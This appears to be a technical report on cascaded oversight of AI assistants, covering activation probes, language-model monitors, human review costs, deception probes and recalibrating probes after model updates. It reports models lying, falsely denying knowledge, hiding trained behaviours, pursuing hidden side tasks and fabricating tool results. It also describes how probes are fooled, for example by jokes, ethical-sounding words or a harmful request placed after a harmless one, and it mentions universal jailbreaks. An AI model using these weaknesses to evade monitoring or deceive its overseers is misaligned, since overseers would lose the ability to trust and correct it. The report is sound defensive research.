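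Anthropic's eighteenfold saving and this one are compatible. Anthropic can use its probe to filter out nearly all traffic because nearly all of it has nothing to do with weapons. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, half the cases are positive, so few are easy to rule out. McKenzie and colleagues also aimed for a high AUROC, which measures how well a system ranks all the cases, whereas Anthropic needs to catch attacks at one very low false positive rate. Anthropic's saving is the better guide for a service that looks for something rare.

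The labels probably make the task look easier than it would be in live use. GPT-4o rated each conversation, and the researchers discarded those with middling ratings or low confidence. Human annotators largely agreed with the labels that remained. A live service also has to handle the ambiguous conversations, which are the ones it would most often need to escalate.

About 100 handwritten test prompts also revealed specific weaknesses:

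- A harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors scored as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".
- Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious request.
- Ethical-sounding words such as "responsible" could lower it too.
- So could placing a harmful request after a harmless one.

The first mistake does little harm in a cascade, because the monitor can correct it. The others are more dangerous, because after a confidently low score the cascade never sends the conversation to the monitor. A probe for false test reports might have a similar weakness if its synthetic training data always expressed dishonesty in the same few phrases. In this study, adding just 32 realistic labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probe, and with more, it outperformed the best prompted monitor.

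### Deployments disclosed in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, is the fullest description of a live service with probes, though it has no figures for cost or escalation. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, use probes in two places. For higher-risk uses, a probe monitors the model's activations as it generates an answer. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the service stops streaming until a separate check clears or blocks the answer. The service also scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity topics, using both probes and an ordinary text classifier, and sends any conversation that either flags to a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard.

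OpenAI tested the complete system on a deliberately difficult set of borderline and high-risk conversations:

| Domain | Caught from the prompt | Caught from the answer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If the overall figure counts a catch at either point, checking both helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. If the two checks had made unrelated mistakes, together they would have caught about 95% of the cybersecurity cases. They caught 80.6%, so they mostly missed the same conversations. The card gives no false positive rate for this test, so the percentages are hard to compare with Anthropic's or Google's. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also says they can cause friction for harmless users, who may retry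 on a less capable model.

In outside testing, however, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels in real time, which ordinary attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the techniques reported to it, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

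OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes misuse safeguards that build on those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a new monitor for misalignment, meaning harmful or unauthorised behaviour that comes from the model itself. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning and actions in real time and can intervene in severe cases. It covers all tool-using requests from outside customers, which would include a coding assistant's sessions. OpenAI says this comes "with significant compute cost" and gives no percentage, but the wording suggests an overhead above 1%. This kind of monitoring is closer to checking an assistant's honesty than anything in the misuse cascades, and so far it appears to use much more compute.

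Anthropic has changed how it handles flagged requests. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an online commentary, quotes the company's announcement that Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answers requests that Claude Fable's classifiers link to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Users are told when this happens. It is unclear from the quoted passage whether the classifiers read activations. The design is still relevant to cascades because a false alarm leads to a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so the operator can flag more requests.

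Google DeepMind has disclosed the least about live use. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes in Gemini products, but all the error rates they report come from offline tests. Of these disclosures, only Anthropic's includes an escalation rate from live traffic.

### Costs outside the published percentages

The compute figures exclude the staff needed to build these systems. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues credit 14 people with work on the probe and classifier infrastructure alone, and Kramár and colleagues thank 15 for adding probes to Gemini's production service. Some of this effort goes into finding bugs. Anthropic found during development and red-teaming that infrastructure bugs can act as jailbreaks, and it now considers end-to-end testing essential.

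Training and testing also take computation. For Google DeepMind, training on long prompts took 22 times as much computation as training on short ones. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, enough to keep 80 of those GPUs busy for a year. McKenzie and colleagues' small research project needed far less, about $7,000 of computing in total, including failed experiments. But for a company with a few thousand users, the fixed costs of training and testing could easily exceed what the cascade saves on monitoring.

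Capturing the activations may add more overhead than the rest of the cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues count only the probe's arithmetic, not any slowdown of the inference engine. Blum and colleagues measured an average throughput loss of 1.84% across the applications they tested, nearly twice the 1% that Anthropic reports for its whole system. Capturing a single layer can add less overhead, but Anthropic's probe reads every layer.

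The published figures also exclude the time when monitors are idle. If an operator keeps its monitors busy only half the time so that escalated users don't queue for long, it needs twice as many GPUs. The 1% then becomes 2%, and adding the 1.84% capture overhead brings the total to nearly 4%. That is still far below the roughly 18% for a monitor that reads everything, which would also need spare capacity. An operator can recover some of the idle time by giving the monitors less urgent work, such as reviewing finished conversations.

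### Harmful cases that the probe passes

In Anthropic's shadow deployment, 94.5% of traffic was not escalated past the probe, so the escalation and flag rates don't measure harmful exchanges in that traffic. Red-teaming gives some idea of what the probe misses, but only when people are trying to get past it under the rules of a bounty programme. Many of the cases in OpenAI's test set came from production traffic or the company's own investigations, so apart from its synthetic examples, the set can't include kinds of misuse that nobody had noticed.

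The direct way to estimate how many harmful exchanges the probe misses is to send the monitor a random sample of those it passed, but this is slow when harmful exchanges are rare. If the monitor reads 100,000 passed exchanges and finds nothing harmful, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 30 per million. For a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, that still allows for about 280 missed cases daily, plus any in the sample that the monitor failed to recognise. Repeating this daily would raise the monitor's workload from 5.5% of traffic to about 6.5%, and after ten days without a find the upper limit would fall to 3 per million.

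## Human review, false alarms and screening for deception

Suppose a service gives a million answers a day and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that detects 90% of deceptive answers, with a false positive rate of 1%, flags 90 of the 100 and also 9,999 of the 999,900 honest answers. Fewer than 1% of these 10,089 flags are correct. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 840 hours a day, or about 120 reviewers working seven hours each.

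A language-model monitor can sit between the probe and the reviewers. If it detects 90% of the deceptive answers it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, it passes on 81 deceptive answers and about 200 honest ones. At five minutes each, these 281 cases take about 23 hours to review, so three or four people can do it, and 29% of the cases they review are deceptive. All these numbers are invented, and five minutes is probably too little for a long coding session. At twenty minutes each, the same cases would take 94 hours.

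The odds show where the improvement comes from. If the two stages err independently, each one changes the odds that a flagged answer is deceptive by the same rule:

odds after the flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate).

The odds that an answer is deceptive start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the probe multiplies them by 90, which gives 1 to 111, and a flag from the monitor multiplies them by 45, which gives about 1 to 2.5. The false positive rate affects the reviewers' workload far more than the detection rate. Halving the probe's false positive rate removes 100 honest answers from that workload, while raising its detection rate from 90% to 99% adds about eight cases.

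The operator usually doesn't know how common deception is. If only 10 answers a day were deceptive, the reviewers would still get about 208 cases, of which only eight would be deceptive.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 23-hour figure assumes that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, whether or not the probe has flagged them. In practice, the monitor may be more likely to wrongly flag the same honest answers as the probe. For example, a short story with a dishonest narrator could trigger both.

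| Share of the probe's false alarms that the monitor also flags | Cases for review | Hours | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 281 | 23 | 29% |
| 20% | 2,081 | 173 | 4% |
| 100% | 10,080 | 840 | 0.8% |

The monitor's false positive rate over all honest answers could be 2% in every row, so a test on randomly chosen honest answers can't show which row applies. The operator has to test the monitor on honest answers that the probe flagged.

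Shared misses do much less damage. Suppose the monitor and the probe each miss 10 of the 100 deceptive answers. The cascade catches 90 if they miss the same 10, and 80 if they miss none in common. The evidence that probes and monitors make different mistakes comes from screening for weapons requests and from McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations, so an operator screening for deception should measure the overlap again.

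### Setting a threshold for an alarm budget

An operator can also start from the number of reviewers. Four people working seven hours can review 336 cases a day. If 81 of those are deceptive, the whole cascade can raise at most 255 false alarms among 999,900 honest answers, or 0.026%.

Gao describes how to choose a threshold that keeps to a budget with 95% confidence:

1. Collect m independent harmless cases that played no part in training the probe.
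2. Record the highest score in each case, because a single alarm is enough to bring in a reviewer.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest. The threshold will be the r-th score, and the system raises an alarm only above it.
4. For each r, calculate a 95% upper bound on the true false positive rate, using a beta distribution with parameters r and m − r + 1. Choose the largest r whose bound is within the budget. If even r = 1 is over budget, set no threshold at all.

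The last rule makes the system abstain when it has too little data, and for r = 1 the reason is easy to see. If harmless cases exceed some score at a rate α, the chance that none of m cases exceeds it is (1 − α)^m. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α).

A false-alarm budget of 5% needs 59 harmless cases, and a budget of 10% needs 29. By the same formula, 1% needs 299 and 0.026% needs about 11,700. These are the minimums for setting any threshold, and they don't indicate how many target cases it will catch.

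The cases also have to be independent. Ten attempts at one task share most of their text and count as one case. Gao applied the rule to four prediction tasks, with these results for the activation probes:

| What the probe predicts | Harmless cases used to set the threshold | 5% budget: false alarms, detection | 10% budget: false alarms, detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes request | 69 | 1.0%, 50.0% | 2.0%, 64.6% |
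| A refusal by the model | 372 | 1.8%, 71.9% | 8.7%, 77.8% |
| An agent obeying an attacker's planted instruction (AgentDojo) | 100 | 0%, 5.3% | 18.7%, 52.6% |
| An agent failing a web task (ST-WebAgentBench) | 23 | abstains | abstains |

On AgentDojo, the rule set the threshold for the 10% budget at the fifth-highest of 100 scores, which gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. In the test, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.67%). If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The harmless cases must therefore have differed between the two sets, which involved different user tasks. The 95% guarantee covers only traffic similar to the data used to set the threshold, and live traffic changes constantly.

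A large dataset can contain few independent cases. The ST-WebAgentBench test set had 2,237 scored moments but only 28 harmless task templates. The calibration set had 23 such templates, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget, so the system abstained even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87. On AgentDojo, a version of the probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the 5% budget it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker.

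A service could also stay within its overall false-alarm budget while one group of customers gets nearly all the false alarms. On AgentDojo, a text-based monitor that Gao used for comparison flagged 2.7% of harmless cases overall, but 14.3% of those in a simulated Slack workspace.

### Linear probes for deception

The opening example assumed 90% detection at a false positive rate of 1%. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) made that look attainable, reporting at least 96% detection at the same rate with Llama-3.3-70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how the training works. The developer presents the same factual statement as the model's answer twice, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression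 learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. Training leaves out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't just learn whether the statement turns out to be true.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a mistake in how the released code set its threshold. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across the ordinary answers used for calibration. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using one score per answer, detection on role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error resembles those Gao warns about, because the false positive rate applied to tokens while the alarms applied to answers.

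The probe also works much better on some kinds of deception than on others. Natarajan and colleagues tested the original recipe on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC was 0.984 when the model had to convince the user of something false in a game, but 0.374, worse than chance, when the model was pressured to misstate known facts. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained about 71% of the variation between 2,000 probes. The best single wording raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset after the fact raised it to 0.797.

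The false alarms suggest that the probe partly detects role-play. It flagged many pieces of harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX from a model that had been instructed to protect Boeing's reputation. A likely cause, according to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, is that when two sets of training examples differ only in their instructions, a probe can learn any difference in style that the instructions produce.

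### Liars' Bench and the 2026 results

Kretschmar and colleagues' Liars' Bench (2025) made these failures easier to measure. It contains seven datasets, with a total of 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open-weight models wrote themselves. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the main result for probes of this type was that they performed close to chance on most of the datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

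In the hardest dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it does. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B's middle layer that mostly scored these lies above the honest answers in the same dataset, with an AUROC of 0.936. But it flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which was set using ordinary requests.

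A second detector, built from role-played personas, flagged 88% of the false denials but also 95% of the true ones, so it was mostly responding to the wording of a denial. Al Zami and colleagues then compared only answers that read "I do not know the answer." A detector built to recognise whether the model knows the answer reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.73 for the best random directions. That is some evidence of a usable signal, but it is far too weak for an alarm. Across all the datasets, with thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each, none of the six detectors they compared caught half the lies on any of the four models, and the best average was 47%.

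If the probe detects 47% of deceptive answers, the results in the opening example are much worse. The probe finds 47 deceptive answers, and the monitor forwards 42 of them for human review, along with the same 200 honest answers.

When a probe misses a lie, the activations may still contain the information needed to detect it. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and found that an ordinary linear probe caught 99% of the lies in the convincing game and none of the false denials of knowledge. A probe trained on labelled examples of those denials caught 81% of the rest. They flagged every answer with a probability above 0.5 and did not fix a false positive rate. To get the same benefit, a service would need labelled examples of the kind of deception it wants to detect.

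Cooney and colleagues studied a harder case by fine-tuning 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as tailoring answers to a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which chance is 0.5. Goldowsky-Dill's type of probe had a median of 0.85 on models instructed to lie and 0.52 on models trained to lie. A probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65 between the same two conditions. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this overstates its accuracy because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

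Hollinsworth and colleagues, who used a much larger training set, report the most encouraging results. They gave coding agents a hidden side task and scored each step with a probe, using 700 runs in one environment and 3,140 in another. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught more side-task steps on all three agents than a monitor that was given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than a monitor using Kimi K3.

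That 1% is a poor basis for a workload estimate because Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold on the harmless steps of the test itself. The rate is also per step, so a long honest session has many chances to set off an alarm. In the environment with longer sessions, they had to ask the agent specifically about a hidden side task to keep false positives down. They warn that false positives may be an obstacle to deployment.

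They also tested seven types of hidden behaviour from Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. Their largest probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on these. The older probe's result is closer to this than it seems, because it scored 0.52 at its fixed threshold but had an AUROC of 0.75. Better training probably explains much of the remaining difference. However, simply comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and to denying the lie did equally well, so the probe added little in this test.

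### Why the second stage needs evidence

In cascades that screen for misuse, the monitor can usually judge from the text alone. Instructions for making a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whatever the model believed when it wrote them. Deception is harder to identify from the text because a false statement could be a lie, a mistake, or an accurate report of a faulty tool's output, and all of these can look the same in the transcript. A monitor that reads only the conversation has to judge by how plausible the answer sounds, which works poorly when the model can write plausible falsehoods.

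Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the model's context already contains clear evidence against it, such as a tool result. This gives the second stage a workable standard. It can check whether the records contradict the claim and whether the contradicting record was already in the assistant's context when it answered. If the records contradict the claim, the user needs a correction, but there is good reason to call the answer deceptive only if the contradicting record was also in the context.

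Take a researcher who asks an assistant to compare two training settings, with five runs of each. The assistant reports that it ran all ten and that the second setting improved accuracy by 2.1 points. The probe flags the report. From the final message alone, the monitor can't tell whether the experiment happened, and the precise figure may even make the report more convincing. With the job scheduler's log and the tool outputs, it can distinguish several cases:

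| What the records show | Reasonable verdict |
|---|---|
| All ten runs finished, and the difference was 1.2 points | false figure, probably a copying error |
| The second set of runs crashed, and the assistant received the error | false, and the assistant had the evidence |
| Nobody started the second set of runs | false, and the assistant had no result to report |
| The tool reported success but returned no figures | invented figure, with a misleading tool as a partial cause |
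| The runs may have taken place on a machine outside the log | undecided until someone finds the missing records |

*Fabrication After Tool Failure (2026)* tested whether an agent would state values that its tools had not returned. With a typical deployment prompt, the agent never did so when the tool reported a server error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, the agent invented one 45.3% of the time. Making tools report failures clearly would prevent many of these fabrications, so probes would not need to catch them.

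The records should come from the system that ran the tools. A results file in the project folder proves little, because the assistant could have written it without running anything. For claims in a fixed form, such as "all tests pass", a simple check like Parikh's is enough. The monitor is more useful for matching loosely worded claims to the right part of a long log. If the answer relies on documents, the monitor needs the passages the assistant retrieved.

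Logs can't be used to determine whether a claim such as "I do not know the answer" is true. The operator can instead ask the model the same question several times in a neutral setting and check whether it answers consistently. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each question ten times and kept only those that got the same answer every time. Doing this for all 10,089 flagged answers would generate about 100,000 extra answers a day, a tenth of the service's traffic, compared with 2,810 if the operator checked only the 281 that the monitor passes on.

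### What reviewers should see

Reviewers need the disputed claim, the request that led to it and the relevant records, preferably side by side. If they get a whole 20,000-token session and a high score, they will spend most of the five minutes looking for the problem. The monitor can save time by quoting the log lines behind its verdict, as long as the reviewer can open the full log to check that the quotes don't omit an earlier successful run.

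Reviewers should probably make a first decision before they see the probe's score and the monitor's verdict. A reviewer who knows that both systems called an answer deceptive may look for reasons to agree, even though 71% of the cases in the example are honest. The form should also allow "can't tell", so that reviewers don't have to guess when records are missing. Including some cases with known answers shows how often reviewers are wrong.

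Some of these cases will contain private conversations or company code. Showing only the relevant records by default limits what reviewers see, and logging each time someone opens other records makes abuse easier to notice.

### Estimating what the probe misses

In the example, the probe passes 989,911 answers, 10 of which are deceptive. If people reviewed a random sample of 1,000 of these answers, they would spend 83 hours and have about a 1% chance of finding a deceptive one.

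A monitor can read a larger sample, but reviewing its false alarms would take a long time. A sample of 100,000 passed answers would be expected to contain one deceptive answer, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 2,000 honest ones. Reviewing those would take 167 hours, seven times as long as reviewing all the cascade's alarms.

The operator can sample more heavily from answers that score just below the probe's threshold, where misses are more likely. If reviewers check one in ten of these answers, each deceptive answer they find counts as ten in the estimate of missed deception. This improves the estimate for misses near the threshold, but doesn't help with lies that the probe confidently scores as honest, which may be more worrying.

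When logs can show whether a claim is true, checking every answer with a program is more promising. Suppose the program finds 40 test reports in a week that don't match the logs, and the probe flagged 30 of them. The probe's estimated detection rate for false test reports is then 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 87%. Because the program also checks answers the probe didn't flag, this is a fair estimate for test reports, though not for other kinds of deception.

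An operator can also make test cases by deleting the test run from a saved session, keeping the report that all tests passed, and running the model over the altered text. The labels are certain, but the model wrote the report when it was true, so the activations may differ from those of a deliberate lie.

### Using verdicts as training labels

Developers can use reviewers' verdicts as labels for retraining the probe, but reviewers see only the answers that the cascade flags. In the example, they label 81 deceptive answers and 200 honest ones. If the developer tests the probe on these, it appears to detect 100% of deceptive answers, because reviewers never saw the ones it missed. Deception is also nearly 3,000 times as common among the labelled answers as among all answers. The honest examples are unrepresentative too, because both the probe and the monitor wrongly flagged every one of them.

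Using the monitor's verdicts instead would provide more labels, but they would be much less accurate. Of the 281 answers the monitor flags as deceptive, 200 are honest, and it marks as honest nine deceptive answers that the probe had flagged. A probe trained on these verdicts would learn the monitor's mistakes. The monitor would then confirm more of the probe's false alarms, and the review time would rise from the 23 hours in the first row of the earlier table towards the 840 hours in the last.

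To limit this bias, the developer can record why each case was selected and give more weight to cases from groups that reviewers sampled lightly. The test set should contain only cases that the probe did not help to choose, such as random samples and contradictions found in the logs. A second reviewer should judge some cases without seeing the first verdict.

Even careful labels can be wrong. Cooney and colleagues used another language model to check one Liars' Bench dataset of multiple-choice questions with supposedly known answers. The checking model's answer differed from the official one for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker could be wrong too, but reviewers who judge free-form answers against incomplete logs will probably disagree at least as often. Dropping every case they mark "can't tell" would make the labels look cleaner but also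 remove the cases that are hardest for the probe and the monitor.

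## Refitting probes when the model changes

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. The same coordinate in the residual stream can represent different things in different models, because each model learns its own representation during training. A probe built for one model can't run on a wider or narrower one, and if the widths match, it runs but its scores are useless. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes did no better than chance.

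A language-model monitor doesn't need retraining when the assistant's activations change, because it reads text. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, gives this as the reason text classifiers are easier to reuse. The monitor still needs testing with each new assistant, which may write longer answers or phrase its claims differently.

Many updates keep the model's architecture. For example, fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, and quantisation stores its numbers in fewer bits so that it runs on less hardware. The old probe still runs after such an update, but its scores may be anywhere from almost right to badly wrong.

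### How often old probes fail

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to quantised and fine-tuned versions of the same models. The probes detected four properties, at six layers each, and Duan ran 2,520 tests in all. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. QLoRA does the same to a quantised model.

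| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests that lost 0.05 or more | Tests that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with bitsandbytes (8-bit or 4-bit) | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation with GPTQ or AWQ | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations to 8 bits | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
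| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The size of the loss depended heavily on what the probe was trained to detect. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes ones and 8% for probes trained to tell unsafe requests from harmless lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning had directly changed how the models handle personal information, which may explain part of the difference. In a smaller comparison, probes run on the model's answer lost 0.082, while those run on the prompt lost 0.030. Honesty checks may therefore also suffer larger losses, since they usually have to be run on the answer.

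The updated activations still contained most of the information. New probes that Duan trained on them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Larger changes to a model can harm a probe less than smaller ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, not yet tuned for chat. Each probe was then applied to the developer's chat version of its model and to a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, many of them containing worked reasoning. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in these later versions, but AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, and the angle did not predict the change. A linear probe's scores change only when activations move along its weight vector w, so part of a rotation can leave them unaffected.

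The signal a probe reads can also persist through long stretches of pretraining. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe was trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, using an OLMo3 checkpoint from step 200,000. It still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Duan's. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also saw a much smaller drop after LoRA fine-tuning, a median of about 0.009 compared with Duan's 0.037, and could not explain the difference. The studies used different models and data. Duan's probes also read only the last token of the prompt, while the probes of Tsatsos and of Shire and Kim averaged over several tokens. Until someone separates these factors, an operator can't assume that a fine-tune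 is safe for a probe and has to test the probe after each one.

### Quantisation

Quantisation looks much safer. *ProbeX* tested 8-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache, and the 4-bit methods AWQ and GPTQ, and none of these four standard formats damaged its probes. Only simple rounding of each weight to the nearest 4-bit value did, lowering the AUROC of a privacy probe at layer 20 by about 0.23. AWQ and GPTQ also use 4 bits, but they choose the rounded values to preserve each layer's output, which probably protects the probe too. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) likewise found that the separation between contrasting concepts in Llama-3.1-8B changed by at most 4.4% when the model was quantised to 8 or 4 bits.

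*ProbeX* includes a check for this kind of damage that needs no new labels. It runs the old labelled examples through the quantised model and subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. It then measures the cosine between this difference and the probe's weights, and divides it by the same cosine in the unquantised model. This ratio was close to zero whenever quantisation had broken the probe. The check found every failure in 53 tests with no false alarms, but the developer had designed it using those same tests. It may also work less well after fine-tuning, because Tsatsos found that angles between directions were a poor guide there.

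### The same ranking with a different number of alarms

AUROC depends only on the ranking of scores, so a model update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC, even though more cases cross a fixed threshold.

In the first section's invented service, the probe escalates 90 of 100 false test reports and 495 of 9,900 honest messages. Suppose each group's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and an update moves every score by half a standard deviation:

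| Change in every score | False reports escalated | Honest messages escalated | Total for the monitor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down by half a standard deviation | 78 | 158 | 236 | 0.98 |
| None | 90 | 495 | 585 | 0.98 |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 96 | 1,248 | 1,344 | 0.98 |

The upward shift more than doubles the monitor's workload. In the earlier queueing example, 13.4 escalations would arrive each second, but the monitors could process only 10, so the queue would grow by about 12,000 cases an hour. The downward shift is easier to overlook because the monitor costs less to run and nobody complains, even though the probe misses 22 false reports instead of 10.

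Shire and Kim measured shifts like these in 16 public model updates, testing two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 tests. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model and kept that threshold for the new one. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. But AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, and all 18 probes would have passed Duan's criteria.

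The share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. When version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, the probe flagged about a twentieth as many harmless prompts, but the share of harmful prompts it caught also fell, from 74% to 37%.

Eight of the eleven failures were in the first group of nine tests, which were mostly updates from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. The other three were in the second group of nine, which were mostly updates between instruction-tuned models and so closer to what a live service does. The groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the cause of the difference. However, a concurrent anonymous study that Shire and Kim describe also found that thresholds move less once a model has been through post-training.

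A small update on safety data can damage a safety probe more than a larger update on general data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data for 25 steps, after which the probe at the worst-affected layer flagged inputs at 21 times its target rate. After 25 steps on general instructions, the probe at the worst-affected layer flagged inputs at 1.6 times the target rate. Further training did not increase the damage in either case, though they trained only one adapter on each dataset.

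The average can also understate the increase in false alarms for some users. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the probe flagged 1.2 times as many harmless prompts overall, but 2.2 times as many harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The larger increase would particularly affect people who work in security.

### Repairs that need no new labels

The simplest repair is to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and move the threshold until the probe flags the intended share. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in their first nine tests, and the average false positive rate was within 2% of its target each time. Counting how many stored prompts cross the old threshold is also a good way to check whether the repair is needed. This check detected 94% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC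 detected 2%.

A new threshold restores the false positive rate but can't restore lost detection. After the largest shift, the repaired Mistral probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) fine-tuned models on as few as five examples and found that recalibration improved accuracy in many cases but worsened it in some. The stored prompts also have to be harmless. When Shire and Kim put ten high-scoring harmful prompts among the 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

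Realignment is meant to repair the ranking as well. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation x into an estimate of the old one. The old probe then scores Ax. For a linear probe with weights w, w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, so the operator can multiply w by Aᵀ once and run the result as an ordinary probe, with no extra work per token.

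Realigning the probe worked in all 111 of Duan's tests that needed a repair, but the standard was lenient. A probe passed if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or scored above 0.70. Shire and Kim checked the false positive rate instead. After realignment with one common type of matrix, the rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of their tests. With a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

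### A full refit

A new model with a different architecture needs a new probe. Training a new probe is also an option for an updated model when less demanding repairs don't fix the existing one.

1. Run the existing labelled transcripts through the new model. The label on a prompt remains valid, since a request for malware is the same request whichever model receives it. The prompts need the new model's own chat template, because a changed template can shift the activations too. Llama 3.1, for instance, adds a default system message that Llama 3 did not have.
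2. Generate new answers wherever the new model would behave differently. Otherwise the probe learns from text that the new model only read and would never write. Honesty labels also need checking, because the new model may know something the old one didn't, and what was an honest mistake may now be a lie.
3. Capture the activations in the production engine, with the quantisation that users will get. The type of GPU seems to matter little. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types, the activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the false positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value.
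4. Choose the layer, training settings and random seed on validation data. The settings may carry over. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose theirs on Qwen3.5-397B and tested four probe designs on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. In seven of the eight cases, the old settings ranked first or second among the 16 or 32 they tried.
5. Set the thresholds on cases that played no part in training. With 1,000 harmless cases and a target of 1%, only ten scores determine the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%.
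6. Run the probe in shadow, scoring traffic without acting on it. If the new model isn't live yet, the operator can replay some of the current prompts through it. At 100 requests per second, replaying 1% of them for a week gives about 600,000 exchanges. That is plenty for measuring the escalation rate, which needs no labels, but the miss rate still depends on labelled cases.
7. Release the model, probe and thresholds as one package. During a gradual rollout, two packages are live at once and each server has to load a matching set. If the operator goes back to the old model, the old probe and thresholds have to go back with it.

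The second step can be difficult when the new model rarely misbehaves. Bakker and Louizos had newer models answer prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and only 1.0% to 4.8% of the answers were unsafe. At that rate, a thousand prompts would yield 10 to 48 positive examples. If a new coding assistant rarely claims to have run tests that it didn't, a developer has to provoke the behaviour to get training data, and provoked lies may differ from spontaneous ones.

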